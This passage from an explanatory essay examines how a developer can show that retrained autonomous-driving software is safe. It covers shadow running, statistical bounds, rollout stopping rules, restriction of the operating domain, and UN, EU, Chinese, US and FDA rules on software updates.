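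Engineers then search for the situations that are hardest for the new version, especially those involving dusk or narrow vehicles, where the account of the change suggests trouble. They can't use this search to estimate a failure rate, but a single realistic lane change with a gap under three seconds refutes a claim that the car always leaves three seconds. If the search finds nothing, the safety case should report how many planted faults the same search caught.

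All of this evidence comes from tests that somebody designed or from recordings. Shadow running and a staged rollout add evidence from current traffic.

### Counting the trips on which two versions differ

In shadow running, the old version drives while the new one receives the same live sensor data but controls nothing, so it can't hurt anybody. Software records each time the new version would have acted differently. Situations come up as often as they do in real driving.

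These records can support the claim about the failure rate. Imagine both versions setting out on the same trip in the same traffic. If they never act differently, the car takes the same path, other drivers see the same car, and the trip ends the same way. The new version can therefore fail only on a trip where the old one also fails, or on a trip where the two versions act differently at some point. Per trip, this gives

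$$P(\text{new fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{the versions ever act differently})$$

The bound holds even though the car's actions change the traffic around it. Until the two versions first act differently, the new one would have done exactly what the old one did, so it would have met the same traffic. After that, the recording no longer shows what would have happened, but the bound treats every trip where the versions differ as a possible failure.

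Suppose an update only corrects the map of one junction, and the old and new versions act differently on 20 of a million trips. With 95% confidence, the true rate of such differences is below 2.9 in 100,000 trips. If the old version fails once in 100,000 trips, the new one therefore fails at most 3.9 times in 100,000. The developer can get this useful bound without judging any of the 20 trips.

For a retrained network, the bound is useless in this form. The old network might turn the steering wheel by 1.31 degrees where the new one turns it by 1.32. Some output differs on practically every trip, so the probability of a difference is close to 1, and the bound doesn't rule out the new version failing on every trip.

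The developer therefore has to define "different" by manoeuvre. The versions might count as different if one changes lanes and the other doesn't, if one brakes hard and the other doesn't, or if their chosen speeds are more than 5 km/h apart. But the proof no longer works, because it relied on identical paths. A car that passes a motorcycle 15 centimetres closer makes the same manoeuvre and may still hit it. A slightly lower speed, kept up for several minutes, can put the car behind a different truck. The bound needs a further term:

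$$P(\text{new fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{different manoeuvre}) + P(\text{same manoeuvres, only new fails})$$

Closed-loop simulation can estimate the last term, but shadow running can't measure it because the new version never steers. The developer has some reason to expect the term to be small if the old version nearly always leaves much more room than the ignored differences use up.

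Even then the bound may be too loose. If the versions choose different manoeuvres on 2% of trips, it allows 2,000 failures in 100,000 trips, against one for the old version. Most of those differences will be harmless, and some will be improvements, such as braking for a motorcycle that the old version missed. To find out, engineers can draw differing trips at random and simulate what the new version would have done from the first difference onwards, with other road users who react to it. If 3,000 such simulations contain no failure, the new version fails on at most about 1 in 1,000 of these trips, and

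$$0.02 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{2}{100{,}000}$$

The bound on the new version is then 3 in 100,000 trips, plus whatever the small differences add. Getting the same limit from trips drawn at random from the whole fleet would take 150,000 simulations instead of 3,000, because the versions agree on 98% of trips. This saving is probably most of the practical value of shadow running for a retrained network, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the simulator.

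### A rollout with a stopping rule

The new version eventually has to drive on real roads. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, when Waymo moves into a new area, it begins with manual driving, then lets the system drive with a trained operator on board, and removes the operator only when it judges the car ready. For a major update, a developer can repeat the stage with an operator, then install the new version in a small part of the fleet and extend it to more cars in steps.

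A small rollout without a failure is weak evidence that an update is safe. Even a version that fails five times as often as the old one has a 61% chance of completing 10,000 trips without a failure. A report of "no significant increase" in failures may only mean that the trial was too short to detect one.

Non-inferiority testing, which comes from drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin beforehand, say 50%, and assumes that the new version is at least that much worse unless the data show otherwise. In the example, the test takes 4.3 million trips, and the new version passes if it fails at most 51 times. A version as good as the old one would fail about 43 times on average and have about a 90% chance of passing. A version 50% worse would fail about 64 times on average and have less than a 5% chance of passing.

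The margin has to be measured against a fixed benchmark, not the previous release. If each of five successive updates is 50% more dangerous than the version before it, the last is 7.6 times as dangerous as the original.

During the rollout, the developer also needs a rule for stopping. The number of trips it takes to expose a rise in failures follows from the old failure rate $p$ and the factor $k$ by which failures have risen:

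$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{2\,(\sqrt{k}-1)}\right)^{2}$$

With 1.645, a version that is no worse has at most a 5% chance of being stopped, and with 1.282, a worse one has a 90% chance of being caught. For a doubling, the expression in brackets is 3.53 and its square is about 12.5, so with one failure in 100,000 trips the result is about 1.25 million trips. The table uses an exact calculation, which differs noticeably only when failures are very few. The last column assumes that the entire fleet runs the new version.

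| Rise in failures | Trips needed | Failures expected at the old rate | Failures expected after the rise | Stop at | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 53,000 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 3 failures | 3 days |
| Double | 1.24 million | 12 | 25 | 19 failures | 62 days |
| 50% | 4.2 million | 42 | 64 | 54 failures | 7 months |
| 10% | 90 million | 900 | 990 | 949 failures | 12 years |

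The developer can stop as soon as the 19th failure happens. Checking every day doesn't cause extra false alarms under this rule, because the count never falls. But a rollout to 5% of the fleet produces only 1,000 trips a day, so it takes 53 days to detect even a tenfold rise in the failure rate. A developer who enlarges the rollout after a quiet week has ruled out little except a much larger rise.

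The calculation treats the old failure rate as known, but that rate changes from month to month with weather and traffic. The developer should therefore compare the new version with cars running the old one in the same weeks. Each version then needs roughly twice as many trips as the calculation gives.

Developers can detect a change sooner by tracking events that are more common than failures. If the car brakes hard once in 1,000 trips, they can detect a doubling of that rate after about 12,400 trips. But retraining can break the link between hard braking and danger, as Waymo's pedestrian-crossing tests suggest. Conservative Bayesian inference is another way to set the size of each stage, based on stated beliefs about the update.

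A stopping rule works only if the developer notices failures and can act on them. Monitoring has to detect events that nobody reports, and each record has to identify the software version. Going back to the old version should take hours. If the failure rate has doubled, the example fleet has one extra failure every five days. Waymo's school-bus hotfix took 12 days to reach the fleet. A rollback that slow would allow about 2.4 extra failures, while a one-day rollback would allow about 0.2. The old version must still work with the current maps, and its old faults will return. In this case it would again miss motorcycles at dusk, so the developer might allow it to drive only in daylight until a better version is ready.

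The rollout directly supports one of the four claims, the one about the failure rate. Together with data on how badly people are hurt, it also supports the claim that the overall risk is acceptable. Monitoring and rollback also support that claim by limiting how many people a bad version can reach.

The public bears the risk of this last test. If the failure rate has doubled and the developer stops at the 19th failure, about nine or ten of those failures would not have happened with the old version. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and a passenger can perhaps agree to ride in a car with new software, but a motorcyclist in the next lane has had no choice. But if the new version would halve the failure rate, keeping it in shadow running for another 62 days would allow about six failures that it would have prevented. The developer doesn't know beforehand which of these cases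 applies, and it earns money from releasing early. That is a good reason to do the harmless tests first and to let somebody outside the company see the stopping rule before the rollout begins.

### Restricting the ODD to make a smaller claim

If the evidence doesn't support a claim about every road, the developer can restrict the ODD and make a narrower claim. Suppose 10 in 100,000 situations are of a kind the tests don't represent, and nine of those involve roadworks or heavy rain. Based on the test results alone, the developer has to allow for a failure in all ten. If the car stays out of roadworks and heavy rain, only one remains, and the failure rate the developer has to allow for falls by about nine tenths without any new tests. Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed lanes.

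But the car or its operator has to recognise the excluded conditions. If it misses 5% of them, 0.45 of the nine excluded situations come back, and the limit rises from 1 to 1.45 in 100,000. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the system to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light and road type, to anticipate when it is about to leave its ODD, and to bring itself to a safe stop at the boundary. After retraining, the developer has to test again whether the system can do this.

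European law on automated parking shows that a regulator can demand more of a system when its domain is narrow. On ordinary roads, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the regulation requires only that the car reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), limits automated valet parking to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. It also makes valet parking the first use that manufacturers can sell in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

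### What the rules ask when software changes

Under the main rules on automated driving, passing a fixed test suite is not sufficient proof that changed software is safe, but the manufacturer largely decides how much new evidence a change requires.

UN Regulation 156 governs how manufacturers manage updates rather than how a car should drive. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists what manufacturers must record for each update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any approved requirement, and confirmation that it has been adequately verified and validated. The regulation doesn't specify how many tests are adequate. The 2021 text reproduced by Lexploria also requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". After retraining a network, they should usually conclude that the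 old results no longer cover the vehicle. But manufacturers make this assessment themselves, and whether an authority examines the update depends on what they conclude.

A newer document from the UN vehicle forum is stricter about learned systems. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update under Regulation 156. Cars may not keep learning by themselves once they are on the road. Regulation 156 has since gained a new series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates cars already on the road has to assign a software identification number to each approved system it assesses, unless it plans no updates for that system. This number helps investigators connect a failure with the software that caused it.

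UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. A later amendment extended it to systems that can also change lanes at up to 130 km/h. The regulation relies on Regulation 156 for updates and lists tests that the car must pass. The testing body chooses the exact parameter values for each test, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to train a network to fit them. The manufacturer must also have its safety concept audited.

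The UN's rules of June 2026 cover much more than driving in motorway lanes. They consist of UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs confirms the number), which is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries with other systems can adopt. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that manufacturers must support their safety case with a combination of simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single validation method is sufficient.

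The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, supported the draft but objected that it doesn't say how many scenarios are "sufficient", which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". The association has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its objection is reasonable, because a developer needs to know when to stop testing and two authorities could judge the same safety case differently. A fixed number of scenarios would not solve this, because manufacturers would then build systems to pass that number of scenarios. The association also complained that the draft doesn't precisely define the scenarios an authority may use for its own confirmatory tests. For a retrained network, that uncertainty is useful, because a manufacturer can't fit the network to tests it doesn't know. It would be better to fix the sampling method and the failure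 rate that the tests have to rule out, while keeping the scenarios secret.

The association also asked for a way to make small changes to the ODD after certification without repeating the whole process. That is reasonable when the change restricts the ODD, but extending it to new roads needs new evidence even if the software stays the same.

The European Union's regulation on driverless vehicles comes closest to the four claims. It includes a minimum set of scenarios, such as a car at up to 60 km/h having to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. Manufacturers then have to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations and explain how they did it. They also have to show that the system is no riskier than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each scenario relevant to safety. The requirement for each scenario matters for updates because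 it means that fewer crashes at intersections can't make up for more danger around school buses.

The regulation suggests one death in 10 million hours of operation as a possible target for the overall risk. By the zero-failure formula, a manufacturer relying on driving alone would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its system meets this target. At half an hour per trip, the example fleet would take more than eight years to drive that many hours, and it would have to start again after retraining. The regulation allows other measures and methods, and in practice a manufacturer has to use them.

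For software changes, the European regulation refers to UN Regulation 156. It also requires the car to record which software was installed at the time of each collision, emergency manoeuvre or system failure. After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, which includes dealing with new traffic scenarios. European regulators thus treat the scenario list as a minimum and recognise that the evidence behind it can go out of date.

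China's representative said in January 2026 that the country's national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The mandatory Chinese standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared in July and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Voluntary standards offer more guidance on the argument itself. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address, but Waymo's 2020 paper notes that it deliberately prescribes no particular design process or safety method. The standard's third edition came out in 2023. Developers who follow it are expected to update the safety case when the product or its surroundings change, and to track measurements that show whether the assumptions still hold. For the retrained car, one assumption might be that the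 old and new versions choose different manoeuvres on no more than 2% of trips. If monitoring finds 4%, the calculation above no longer applies.

ISO 34502 describes a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, and ISO 34505:2025 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. A proposal at the UN forum, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would mention both as sources of evidence, the first for assessing scenario coverage and the second for generating test cases. That role is sensible, but a developer can follow both standards carefully and still have no estimate of how often the car fails outside the scenarios.

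The framework from SUNRISE, a European research project, takes scenarios from a database that the operators keep updating, selects those that fit the ODD and the driving task, assigns them to simulators or test tracks, and feeds the results into a safety case. *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* applies it to automated truck docking. Before testing, developers set coverage targets and rules for when to stop. Since they can't test everything, they also have to argue explicitly that the tests leave no significant gap that could create an unreasonable risk. Updating the database makes outdated scenarios less of a problem than in a stored suite, but developers still need another way to support the argument about gaps.

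### Approval before release, recall after it

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, intervenes when a defect appears. The American carmakers' association argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to approve safety cases before release. The new global regulation doesn't change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and a country that decides it can't must tell the UN forum why. NHTSA has also started to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is taking comments until July 2027 and that its proposed topics include a chapter on safety management systems.

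A system based on recalls lets a developer repair a fault quickly. Waymo began installing its school-bus hotfix six days after its safety committee decided on it. A long approval process could have kept the faulty version on the road longer. But under a recall system, outside examination starts only after something has gone wrong. In December 2025, more than three months after the release that caused the fault, NHTSA asked for Waymo's tests of the relevant behaviour.

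In principle, approval moves that examination to before the update's release, so an authority can demand the missing evidence while the old version is still in use. But under the European regulation, the authority mostly reviews documents, makes spot checks and runs selected tests. It would have found the school-bus fault only if someone there had thought to test for it. The carmakers' association doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN rules envisage. And if a manufacturer wrongly concludes under Regulation 156 that an update affects nothing relevant to approval, the authority may not examine it at all.

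American regulation of medical devices offers a way to combine early review with frequent updates. Since December 2022, the law has let a company ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024 on AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company that makes a program for detecting bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals introduce a new type of scanner. If a retrained version meets the agreed criteria, the company can release it without a new application. The approval doesn't cover versions that fail the criteria or changes outside the plan.

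This approach comes closest to approving a retrained model on preset tests alone, but the FDA reviews the tests, the data and the permitted changes beforehand, and the company must explain how it keeps test data separate from training data. Brain-scan software is easier to test than driving software because doctors can label each scan and the program's answer doesn't alter the next patient's scan, whereas a car's actions alter the traffic it meets next. A similar plan for driving would therefore need more than a test set. It could, for instance, limit retraining to motorcycle detection, require a new sealed sample and a period of shadow running for each version, and set in advance how many failures would stop the rollout.
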